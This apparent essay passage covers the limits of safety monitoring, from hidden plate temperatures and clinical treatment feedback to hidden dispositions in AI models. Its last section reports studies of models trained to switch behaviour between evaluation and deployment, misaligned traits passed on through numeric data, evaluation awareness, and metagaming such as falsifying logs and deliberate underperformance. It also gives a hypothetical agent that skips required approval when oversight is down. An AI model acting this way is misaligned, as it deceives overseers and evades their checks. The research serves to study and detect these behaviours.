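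### How monitoring differs from testing

Neither result transfers directly to post-deployment monitoring, because Srivastava assumes an evaluator with no deployment data and Liu assumes one with only evaluation transcripts. A monitor samples real use, so triggers appear in its sample as often as they do in users' inputs. With the earlier numbers, a 95% chance of finding a trigger requires about 30,000 random tests but only nine real inputs. Srivastava accordingly lists deployment monitoring among the safeguards that should supplement testing.

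However, monitoring can only sample use that has already happened. Monitoring a fleet of cars from May to September may yield no data on driving in snow, and the agent that fails after 20 days will have shown no failures by day 19. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* expresses the hope that past queries are representative of future ones for many kinds of risk. That is often reasonable for the general mix of topics in a popular chatbot, but much less so for misuse, because people who get refused try something else.

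The system may also have changed since the record began. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the public documentation of 13 providers (seven model developers and six hosting companies). None of them published enough to connect a safety evaluation to the system that users reach, which also depends on moderation layers, routing rules and updates. Small experiments with deployed models, including one that ran for 30 days, found that behaviour can vary over time and between hosts, and outsiders have no clear way to tell why. An outside monitor who pools six months of conversations may therefore be combining several different systems. The review covered only public documents, so the provider may well have the version history and could count each version separately. But if a version handles only 500 tasks before the next update, the chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure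 is 39%.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* includes this limit in its definition of a certificate. Each certificate specifies the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of components it covers, and it doesn't transfer if any of these changes.

Monitoring also finds a failure only after people have been exposed to it. If 30% of real inputs trigger harmful answers, the nine inputs that reveal the problem will on average produce almost three of them. A product with 100,000 conversations a day would give 30,000 such answers on its first day, whether or not reviewers had read any. A small trial release reduces the damage while keeping the inputs realistic. It helps less with very rare failures, which take many uses to show up, and it does not justify waiting to see whether a catastrophic one happens.

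For more data to help, the harm must also be visible when it occurs. The camera records every heating of the plate under real conditions, but it never shows the harm. Driving somewhere else can fix a lack of snow in a tester's data, but the plate's operator needs another instrument.

A laboratory test can sometimes reveal what monitoring can't, because engineers can attach a thermometer there even if the robots they sell don't have one. But the laboratory conditions may be unrealistic, and there are no temperature measurements from robots in use to compare with the test results. Collecting more data from both places won't let the engineers apply the laboratory measurements to robots in use unless they have a reason to think that plates heat up in the same way in both.

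### A question to ask before collecting more data

An operator who wants to spend money on monitoring can begin by naming the safe and the unsafe state that the new data should separate. The question is then whether the new observation, together with what the operator already records, would have different probabilities under the two. For a plate at 40 °C and one at 80 °C, the answers might look like this:

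| Proposed data | Different probabilities? |
|---|---|
| Another year of pictures | No |
| Twenty more cameras of the same kind | No |
| Pictures that include a heat-sensitive label on the plate | Yes, if the label changes colour between the two temperatures |
| A log of the heater's power | Yes, if a hotter plate tends to follow higher power use |
| Reports of burns | Yes, if people touch the plate, but only after somebody gets hurt |

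Hiring more people to review the footage isn't in the table because it adds no observations.

Even if the answer is yes, that may not be enough to be useful, so the operator also needs to estimate how large the difference is, how much error the readings share, and whether enough readings will arrive before the decision. The operator can test this directly by bringing plates to both temperatures, checking them with a thermometer, and comparing the new observations.

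A "no" is harder to establish by experiment. If the operator compares 100 sensor readings from each temperature, random variation in the difference between the averages is about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to hide a real difference of 0.01 standard deviations. Finding no difference therefore doesn't show that a larger dataset would be useless. A physical argument is better for the colour camera, because the camera records visible light and metal at 80 °C gives off practically none.

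## Hidden physical conditions and missing outcomes

In the wax experiment behind the heated-plate example, the colour camera did record some signs of danger, so the researchers could measure how much it missed and how often the robot failed as a result. Ice on a road poses a similar problem. So do patients whom doctors treat because of an alarm, since nobody finds out how they would have done without treatment.

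### Wax and rice

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2026), a later version of the wax study, tested robots that use latent world models. These are neural networks that compress each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predict how those numbers will change after each action. A classifier labels latent states as safe or unsafe, and a safety filter overrides the robot's planned action if the model predicts that it will lead to an unsafe state.

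An estimation gap occurs when the robot's current observations don't show whether it is violating a constraint. A prediction gap occurs when the observations show a failure once it happens but don't allow the robot to predict it reliably.

Kim and colleagues used the pan of wax to study the estimation gap. The wax had to stay below 72 °C, and the robot's normal controller left the pan on the hotplate, so the safety filter had to lift it in time. A filter that used colour and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter that used only colour images failed in 17 of 20. It did intervene, but the "safe" action it had learned was usually to leave the pan on the hotplate. Given a recorded sequence in which the robot lifted the pan, the colour-only model wrongly predicted that the wax would still overheat.

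For the prediction gap, the robot had to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, without causing a spill. Rice on a plate is easy to see, but the colour camera can't show whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

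### Measuring what the camera misses

Kim and colleagues measure the estimation gap with mutual information, the amount by which an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before the observation and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty after it. Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes. To estimate it, they trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the compressed observation.

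| | Colour camera | Extra sensor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax: uncertainty removed | 22% | 80% | 85% |
| Wax: classifier accuracy | 87% | 97% | 98% |
| Rice: uncertainty removed | 96% | 22% | 97% |
| Rice: classifier accuracy | 99% | 84% | 99.5% |

Mutual information is a better diagnostic than accuracy because a classifier can be accurate without removing any uncertainty. If only 10% of moments are unsafe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time, which beats the 87% accuracy for the wax, but its mutual information with the true state is zero.

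The method gives only a lower bound, so a low score may mean that the classifier was too simple to find information that was there. The wax scores also come from a final evaluation on just four recordings, a tenth of the 40. And a high score doesn't rule out an ambiguous pair. Suppose half of all plates are hot, and one hot plate in 100 looks exactly like a cool one. The pictures then remove 96% of the uncertainty, but a monitor still can't certify any plate that looks cool.

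The score for the rice was also 96%, although the robot couldn't predict spills, because mutual information here measures only what the camera shows about the present. To find the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues ran each model 16 steps ahead and compared its predictions with what happened. Even then, the overall scores with and without the touch sensor were almost the same (0.991 and 0.988 out of 1), and the difference became clear only in cases where the two models disagreed.

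### Training with a sensor that the robot later lacks

A robot may have to work without an infrared camera even if its developers have one in the laboratory. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a third model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials with this model's filter, which also received only colour images.

This is consistent with the argument that a better algorithm can't make up for missing observations. The new model's latent state removed only about 15% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, no more than the ordinary colour model's. The new model had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, but it still couldn't tell when to lift, so it tended to act earlier than the filter with the infrared camera, and at much more variable temperatures. The limit on approvals doesn't apply to actions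 like lifting the pan, which are safe whether the wax is hot or cool. The drawback is unfinished cooking, which the lift rate doesn't measure.

The rice experiment shows the downside more clearly because pouring is safe with an empty bottle and unsafe with a full one. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set the highest predicted spill probability at which the robot may pour, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. They then tested each model on 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

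| | Poured from a full bottle (false admission) | Refused an empty bottle (wrongful refusal) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 82% | 96% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 40% | 54% |

If the two bottles looked exactly alike, the error rates would add up to at least 100%. The colour-only result is so close to this that chance could explain the difference. Calibration brought the spill rate down to near the target, but without the touch sensor, this was because the system refused nearly everything. The comparison is slightly rough because full bottles were scored by spilled grains and empty ones by tilt.

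These experiments measure the size of the problem for one robot arm and two tasks that the researchers chose because they could control what was visible. The results are good evidence that the problem affects real machines, but the failure rates don't carry over to other robots.

### A representation that leaves out the danger

A system can also lose safety-relevant information after its sensors have recorded it. The network's encoder, which compresses the observations, keeps what is useful for its training task and may discard information needed to tell whether the system is safe. Mootz and colleagues prove that a safety filter can then report "safe" indefinitely, with no error in its own model, while the physical system becomes increasingly dangerous.

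Their example has two coordinates, which change according to

$$\dot x_1 = c\,x_2 + u \quad\text{and}\quad \dot x_2 = -a\,x_2 + b\,x_1,$$

where $u$ is the control input. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and discards $x_2$. The system is safe as long as

$$h = (1-x_1) - \ell x_2 \ge 0.$$

Set $c=0$, so that $x_2$ has no influence on $x_1$, and $a=-1$, so that $x_2$ grows by itself. Let $\ell = 0.5$, let the controller do nothing ($u=0$), and start with $x_1 = 0$. Then $x_1$ stays at 0 forever. If $x_2$ also starts at 0, it stays there, and $h$ is always 1. If $x_2$ starts at 0.1, it grows exponentially, and

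$$h(t) = 1 - 0.05\,e^{t},$$

which falls below zero after about three units of time and keeps falling.

A filter that checks $1-x_1$ reports a margin of 1 in both runs. Its model predicts $x_1$ perfectly, so a check for prediction errors finds none. Because the two runs produce identical records of $x_1$ and $u$, every monitor that receives only those records must give the same result for both, even if it uses the whole history. No certificate exists either, because it would have to assign one value to $x_1=0$ that never exceeds the true margin, and in the second run that margin falls without limit.

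The proof depends on three features of the example, and a designer can do better if any of them is absent:

- If $x_2$ affects $x_1$, a monitor can calculate it as $(\dot x_1 - u)/c$. If $c$ is only 0.01, however, the calculation multiplies any error in the measured $\dot x_1$ by 100.
- If $x_2$ is stable, it stays within a limited range, and the designer can allow for the worst value. With $x_1=0.5$, $b=1$, $a=0.8$ and a starting value of $x_2$ between −0.5 and 0.8, $x_2$ never exceeds 0.8. The true margin is therefore at least 0.1, although the filter reports 0.5. With $a=0.4$, $x_2$ rises towards 1.25 and the true margin falls to −0.125, while the filter still reports 0.5.
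- If $x_2$ can reduce the margin by only a limited amount, the designer can subtract that amount in advance, even if $x_2$ itself grows forever.

Mootz and colleagues turn this into a general bound. They define the fibre defect as the largest drop in the true safety margin between a chosen reference state and any reachable state that shares its representation. If the filter's reading is correct for the reference state, the true margin in each of these states is at least the reading minus the fibre defect. Errors in the filter's model can lower the guaranteed margin further.

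They also simulated a cart that balances a pole and must stay on a track. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed discards the cart's position. In two runs with identical latent histories, one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds.

The results were less dramatic for trained encoders. Half of the 60 small encoders were trained with an extra incentive to preserve the cart's position, which cut the median estimated fibre defect from 0.80 to 0.03. The error of the latent model, which a monitor might check instead, was if anything higher with the incentive. The estimates were compatible with a useful safety bound for 29 of the 30 encoders with the incentive and none of the others. Yet 59 of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track, so a system without a certificate may still behave safely.

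The constructed example proves that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often trained encoders discard something important. Measuring that requires the true state, which the researchers had in simulation. An operator who has only images would first need another source for it.

### When the log comes from somebody who knew more

Even a complete log of visible events can lead to the wrong conclusion if the person who chose the actions knew something the log omits. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives a small numerical example, which is easier to follow as a story about ice.

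A road is icy half the time. Driving fast is always safe when the road is dry but safe only 10% of the time when it is icy. A human driver who can see the ice never drives fast on it, and she drives fast half the time when the road is dry. Over 1,000 stretches of road, she drives fast on 250, all dry, without an accident. The log records speed and accidents but not ice, so driving fast appears 100% safe.

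A controller trained on this log can't detect ice either. If it drives fast on all 1,000 stretches, it will be safe on 55% of them: the 500 dry ones and 50 of the icy ones. Jing and Nakahira call such a shift in the statistics "spurious" because the road and the car haven't changed. More log entries from the same driver would make the 100% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

In general, let $W$ be the hidden variable and $\pi^b(u\mid x,W)$ the driver's probability of choosing action $u$. The log gives

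$$P_{\text{offline}}(x'\mid x,u) = \frac{E_W\big[P(x'\mid x,u,W)\,\pi^b(u\mid x,W)\big]}{E_W\big[\pi^b(u\mid x,W)\big]},$$

whereas the controller will face

$$P_{\text{online}}(x'\mid x,u) = E_W\big[P(x'\mid x,u,W)\big].$$

The two agree if the driver's choice doesn't depend on $W$. The same difference could mislead a company that removes the human supervisors from an AI system after a year without incidents, because the log contains only the risky actions that the supervisors allowed.

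Jing and Nakahira's certificate starts from a reference policy $\pi$, a fixed rule for choosing actions. Let $Q^\pi(x,t,u)$ be the probability of staying safe until the end of the run if the controller takes action $u$ now and follows the reference policy afterwards. The certificate permits an action only if

$$Q^\pi(x,t,u) \ge E_{U\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(x,t,U)\big],$$

that is, if it is at least as safe as the reference policy's average action. Suppose the reference policy chooses at random among five actions with safe probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 70%. The average is 84%, so the controller may take any of the first three.

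At least one action always passes, because the best action can't be worse than the average. No permitted action lowers the expected probability of staying safe, so if the reference policy starts with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the expected probability remains at least $1-\varepsilon$ throughout the run.

The difficult part is to estimate $Q^\pi$ from a log that omits the hidden variable. One method uses a mediator, a recorded variable through which the action has all its effect. In the ice story, the driver's command could be the action and the car's actual speed the mediator. Suppose a glitch unrelated to the ice sometimes makes the car go fast when she has chosen to go slowly. A third of these accidental fast stretches are dry and two-thirds are icy, so 40% of them are safe. When she chooses to go fast, 100% are safe. She chooses to go fast 25% of the time, and weighting the two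 rates by her choices gives

$$0.25\times 100\% + 0.75\times 40\% = 55\%,$$

which is the right answer, even though nobody recorded the ice.

This result depends on the glitch being unrelated to ice. If the car is more likely to speed up by accident on icy roads, the estimate will be wrong, and the error can't be detected from the log. The certificate also requires the hidden variable to be independent of the past once the visible state is known. That could hold for ice that depends only on location, but it fails for a worn brake or a hot plate, because the brake stays worn and the plate stays hot from one moment to the next. The reference policy must also be safe enough at the start.

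In Jing and Nakahira's driving simulation, the certified controller met its target of an 80% chance of staying safe, but a standard method that relied on the log's statistics did not. However, they gave their controller an unbiased estimate of $Q^\pi$, which the standard method couldn't use. The simulation therefore supports the certificate's logic but doesn't show that an operator could estimate $Q^\pi$ well from a real log.

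*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that a physical model of the system is safe and derives a monitor that checks whether the sensor readings are compatible with the model, assuming a limit on sensor error. For example, if a thermometer is never off by more than 3 °C, a reading of 56 °C means the plate can't be at 60 °C. The guarantee is strong, but someone has to justify the 3 °C limit with evidence other than the readings.

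### When treatment changes the outcome

An engineer can usually measure a hidden temperature with another instrument. But medical models often predict what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, which no instrument can measure.

Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate unless doctors intervene. It raises an alarm for 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat every patient with an alarm and nobody else. The rows below differ only in how effective the treatment is.

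| Deteriorations that treatment prevents | Patients who deteriorate after an alarm | Patients who deteriorate without an alarm | Apparent sensitivity | Alarms that appear correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Half | 40 | 20 | 67% | 25% |
| Three-quarters | 20 | 20 | 50% | 12.5% |
| All | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the model raised an alarm. In the last row, the model and the treatment together save 80 patients, yet the model appears useless. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a victim of its own success. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* similarly argues that putting a model into use can invalidate its predictions, because its developers used data from patients it had not yet affected.

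A second hospital could have the same record as the third row for a different reason. Suppose only 40 of its 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment, its model raises alarms for 160 patients but catches only 20 of those 40, and the treatment does nothing. Both hospitals record 160 alarms, 20 deteriorations after an alarm and 20 without one, but the first has a good model whose alarms save 60 patients, while the second has a poor model whose alarms save nobody. A monitor that receives only these counts can't determine which hospital should replace its model.

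Researchers use the term selective labels for the wider problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes become known. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The repayment record is blank, so the gap is easy to notice. A treated patient's record contains an outcome, so an analyst may use it without realising that it doesn't show what would have happened without treatment.

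*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines how treatment decisions can also make a harmful model look accurate. For example, a model might label 100 patients as unlikely to survive, of whom 60 would die with full treatment. If doctors withhold treatment because of the label and 90 die, the model's predictions appear to be 90% correct. Stable, rising or falling accuracy therefore doesn't prove whether a tool is helping.

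### Evidence from clinics

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, shows how hard it can be to interpret a deployed tool's figures. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that, in a validation at a large academic centre, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63; chance would give 0.5.

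Successful treatment seems unlikely to be the whole explanation for such a poor result. By the rough arithmetic of the worked example, a model with a true sensitivity of 80% would appear to miss two-thirds of cases only if treatment prevented 70 of the 80 deteriorations that the model caught. That effect seems too large, so the model probably did miss many patients. But we can't tell from the published figures how much of the shortfall, if any, came from treatment.

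*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses TREWS, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Studies of TREWS in use found that it reduced deaths and organ failure and led doctors to order antibiotics sooner. But because doctors act on the predictions, a monitor cannot observe the untreated outcomes needed to check them.

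Monitoring only the patients who received standard care is misleading on its own, because doctors tend to leave low-risk patients untreated. Feng and colleagues therefore compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time. They prove that this can work if, among patients with the same predicted risk, treatment is unrelated to how they would have done without it. It can also work if doctors select patients in other ways, as long as the resulting bias stays constant.

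Suppose 30% of patients at a certain risk score would develop septic shock without extra treatment. Doctors notice and treat the sickest, and only 10% of the rest develop it. If this 20-point difference stays the same, a rise from 10% to 15% among untreated patients means that the risk without extra treatment for all patients with that score has risen from 30% to 35%. But if doctors get better at choosing whom to treat, the untreated rate may stay at 10% while the true risk rises. As doctors come to trust the model, they also leave fewer high-risk patients untreated, so a rise in risk can take longer to detect.

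Feng and colleagues tried their method on surgical records, with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they kept the model fixed. When they kept retraining the model, it stayed well calibrated. This shows that the method can find a change in real records, but the records can't confirm the assumptions that make the alarm meaningful.

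Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint, estimate the missing outcomes from the effect of the treatment. If $C$ is the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the model causes, the corrected share of correct alarms is

$$P(\text{deteriorates}\mid\text{alarm}) - \frac{C}{P(\text{alarm})}.$$

In the third row of the table, the alarms reduce the rate of deterioration from 10% to 4%, so $C=-0.06$. The correction gives $0.125 + 0.06/0.16 = 50\%$, which is the true figure. But a hospital doesn't observe $C$, so it has to estimate it from how many more patients received treatment and how much the treatment helped them. If the hospital thought treatment lowered treated patients' risk by 20 percentage points when the true reduction was 37.5, the corrected figure would be 32.5% instead of 50%.

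In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, a 16-point rise in the treatment rate made the model's sensitivity appear about 40% lower than it was and its share of correct alarms about 65% lower. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, but the researchers had created the simulated patients and so knew the outcomes that a hospital lacks. In a hospital, the correction assumes that analysts have accounted for every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, which no test on the records can confirm. It also assumes that the model influences care only through its alarms.

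A hospital could obtain some of the missing information by withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) treats randomised trials as the ideal way to measure a model's benefit, because they compare the outcomes of patients with and without the alerts. The hospital can then estimate the average effect, but it still can't know what would have happened to a particular treated patient without treatment. Ansari and colleagues object that once a tool has become part of normal care, withholding it may put patients at risk.

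## Hidden dispositions in AI models

A disposition is what a system would do under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions arise. Glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. An AI model may be disposed to comply with a kind of request that no user has made yet, or to act differently when it classifies a conversation as a test. Dispositions matter to operators because a safety constraint has to hold in future conversations as well as recorded ones.

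Suppose a company lets a model pay invoices, but the model must get a manager's approval for anything above £10,000. In its first year, the model asks for approval all 4,000 times it should. This record is consistent with a disposition to ask every time, but also with a disposition to ask when the approval system is online and pay immediately when it is down, because the system was never down that year. The 3/n bound lets the company be 95% confident that the model skips approval for fewer than one in 1,300 payments above £10,000 made while the approval system is online, but it doesn't cover payments made while the system is down.

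A disposition differs from a hidden fact about the world, such as the temperature of the heated plate, because it covers many situations that haven't happened. One thermometer reading would show the plate's temperature at that moment, but no single reading can establish a disposition. In some ways a disposition is easier to investigate. The company can copy the model, switch off the approval system in a test, and run the copy a thousand times. It also has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while the plate's operator is missing a measurement. But nobody can work out from billions of weights what a model will do in every situation, and the company can test what the model does when the approval system fails only if it has thought of that possibility.

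The test must also reproduce the condition that triggers the behaviour. If a model behaves differently when it expects nobody to check its work, a test that it recognises as a test won't show the difference.

### A model trained to switch

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this problem into a theorem about alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend across all situations. He makes three assumptions:

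1. The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of situations.
2. The model's behaviour can depend on a cue that tends to accompany evaluation, such as the wording of the system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation).
3. At least two possible policies behave identically in the evaluation and differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, both policies produce the same transcripts, so no test of that kind can show which one the model has. The same is true in Liu's theorem about histories that an evaluation never reaches.

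The theorem follows almost entirely from its third assumption, which is that the evaluation can't distinguish between the policies. The theorem is correct, but it matters for a particular model only if training could plausibly have produced the second policy.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in real use can diverge. Let $V$ be the total variation distance between the model's actions in the two settings, and let $I(Z;R)$ be the information that the model's inputs $Z$ carry about which setting $R$ it is in. If the two settings are equally common, then

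$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

If a model's inputs carry no information about whether it is being tested or in real use, its actions have the same distribution in both settings. If the best possible guess based on the inputs is right 60% of the time, any kind of action can be at most about 20 percentage points more frequent in real use than in tests. An action that never happens in tests could therefore still happen about 20% of the time in real use. To guarantee a difference of at most one point, the tests would have to be so realistic that the best guess was right no more than 50.5% of the time.

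In one simulation, two software agents had similar failure rates in testing but very different ones in deployment. Each agent had to cross a bridge over lava, and in the tests the bridge always had blue guardrails. One agent was always careful, while the other took a risky shortcut when the guardrails were missing. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In simulated deployment, where guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

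Post-deployment monitoring would work well here, because an operator who could see the agent fall would have a 96% chance of seeing a fall within five runs. The testers missed the disposition because they never removed the guardrails, which are often removed in real use.

In a demonstration with a language model, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples. The examples paired each user prompt with two system prompts, one announcing an evaluation and the other a deployment. The model learned to output the label "refuse" after the evaluation prompt and "comply" after the deployment prompt. It produced only these labels, so the experiment involved no harmful text. On new user prompts, it gave the intended label every time under both system prompts. An evaluator who used only the evaluation prompt would have seen the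 model output "refuse" every time.

The switch worked much less well when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts. In 2,880 cases, half meant to signal evaluation and half deployment, the model produced a valid label only 960 times. All but one of those labels were "refuse", including 501 of the 502 it gave in the deployment cases. The model had therefore learned to respond to two particular system prompts, not to tell tests from real use in general. Santos-Grueiro reports a "policy risk gap" of 0.84, the drop from 100% correct labels to 15.9%. Most of that gap comes from the two-thirds of outputs that had no valid label, though he interprets it as uncertainty about which policy is active.

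The demonstration shows that a current language model can have a policy that one fixed evaluation can't reveal. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a policy. Santos-Grueiro argues that because the switch was easy to train, we can't rely on training to favour simpler policies without one. But he trained the model directly on opposite answers to the same user prompt. Ordinary developers don't do that, so in their models a switch would have to arise by accident or because it led to better scores.

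### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Checking the training data can fail to rule out unwanted dispositions even if every item looks harmless, as Cloud and colleagues showed in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes how they prompted a "teacher" language model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree, had it generate data consisting only of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

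Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, which is more relevant to safety than a favourite animal. The student produced harmful outputs even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the data. They call the phenomenon subliminal learning, and found it mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

The usual explanation for that condition is geometric, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets it out for small changes to the weights. Let teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher's bias moves its weights a distance $\varepsilon$ in some direction $u$, where $u$ has length 1. Training on the teacher's numbers then moves the student's weights by a small step $s$. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

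$$\|s\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\, s\cdot u.$$

If the step is small enough, the second term is larger, so the student moves closer to the teacher whenever $s\cdot u$ is positive, meaning that the step points partly in the teacher's direction. Imitating the teacher's numbers tends to produce such a step, because a move in that direction produced those numbers. The same move also strengthens the preference for owls. A student that starts from different weights might learn to produce similar numbers through changes unrelated to owls.

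Shared starting weights help a great deal but aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small Pythia models on number sequences from teacher models with a favourite animal. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median increase in those runs |
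|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is in the probability the student assigns to the animal's name. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote the text itself and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Here Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's starting model. In larger-scale tests of this method, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A developer therefore can't rule out the effect just by choosing a teacher from another family.

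Researchers dispute how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In its experiments, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared in full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found the effect after full fine-tuning of a Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

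Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that a trait learned this way can depend on the system prompt, matters more for monitoring. They trained one student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When asked about animals under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 0.9% under the default system prompt of Qwen, the model they had started from. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. For an operator, this fragility is also a problem, because tests under the wrong system prompt would find almost no sign of the preference.

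The numbers in these experiments carry a signal. When Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random draw from the teacher's number frequencies, between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in Pythia, though only 5% to 36% in a second model family. An inspector with comparable data from an unbiased teacher could notice that the frequencies differ, but couldn't infer from how often a model writes 347 that the student will love owls or give harmful advice. This evidence shows that data inspection can miss a disposition, but most of it concerns simple preferences, often in very small models, so it doesn't establish how often inspection misses a dangerous one.

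### When a model recognises a test

A model can behave differently in tests only if it picks up on something that sets them apart. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Researchers most often measure whether a model says it is being tested, by searching its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test".

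Such remarks can become common without anyone training the model to make them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on a reinforcement learning run, in which a model is rewarded for successful answers. OpenAI explains in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that the run was part of training its o3 model and came before any safety training. During the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked on being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

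This partly answers the question the Llama experiment left open, because it shows that a model can start to pick out alignment tests by itself. But it doesn't show that the model then behaves differently. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose during the run. However, OpenAI found that remarks about tests did influence how often the released version of o3 misbehaved.

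The 2026 post studies metagaming, its term for the broader habit of reasoning about how somebody will grade or supervise a task. Metagaming also increased in more recent training runs at OpenAI. In a test of whether a model will falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of the reinforcement learning run to 2.7% by the release of o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

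That may be a success. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about supervision. Although OpenAI has the weights, the training history and the full written reasoning, in March 2026 it was still working on a way to distinguish between these explanations. In another test, which checks whether a model deliberately underperforms, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

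Some models also appear to detect tests without mentioning them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models with a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. At its best layer, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested, with correlations always below 0.19.

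The probe may have responded partly to topic and style, because the test prompts came from published benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats. But it was picking up more than that. Heidari and colleagues report that when they pushed the activations of four of the models towards the "test" side, three of them wrote more about being under evaluation.

Models' spoken awareness of being tested seems to have only a modest effect on test scores so far. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* summarises work by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. In that work, models voiced this awareness in about 3% to 6% of runs and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs. Even if awareness caused the whole difference, it would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point at the top of both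 ranges. Awareness may not have caused the whole difference, since the most blatantly harmful requests may also look most like tests.

But that calculation leaves out unspoken awareness of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few remarks about tests, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware without saying so. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model became more likely to take misaligned actions in scenarios designed to elicit them. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

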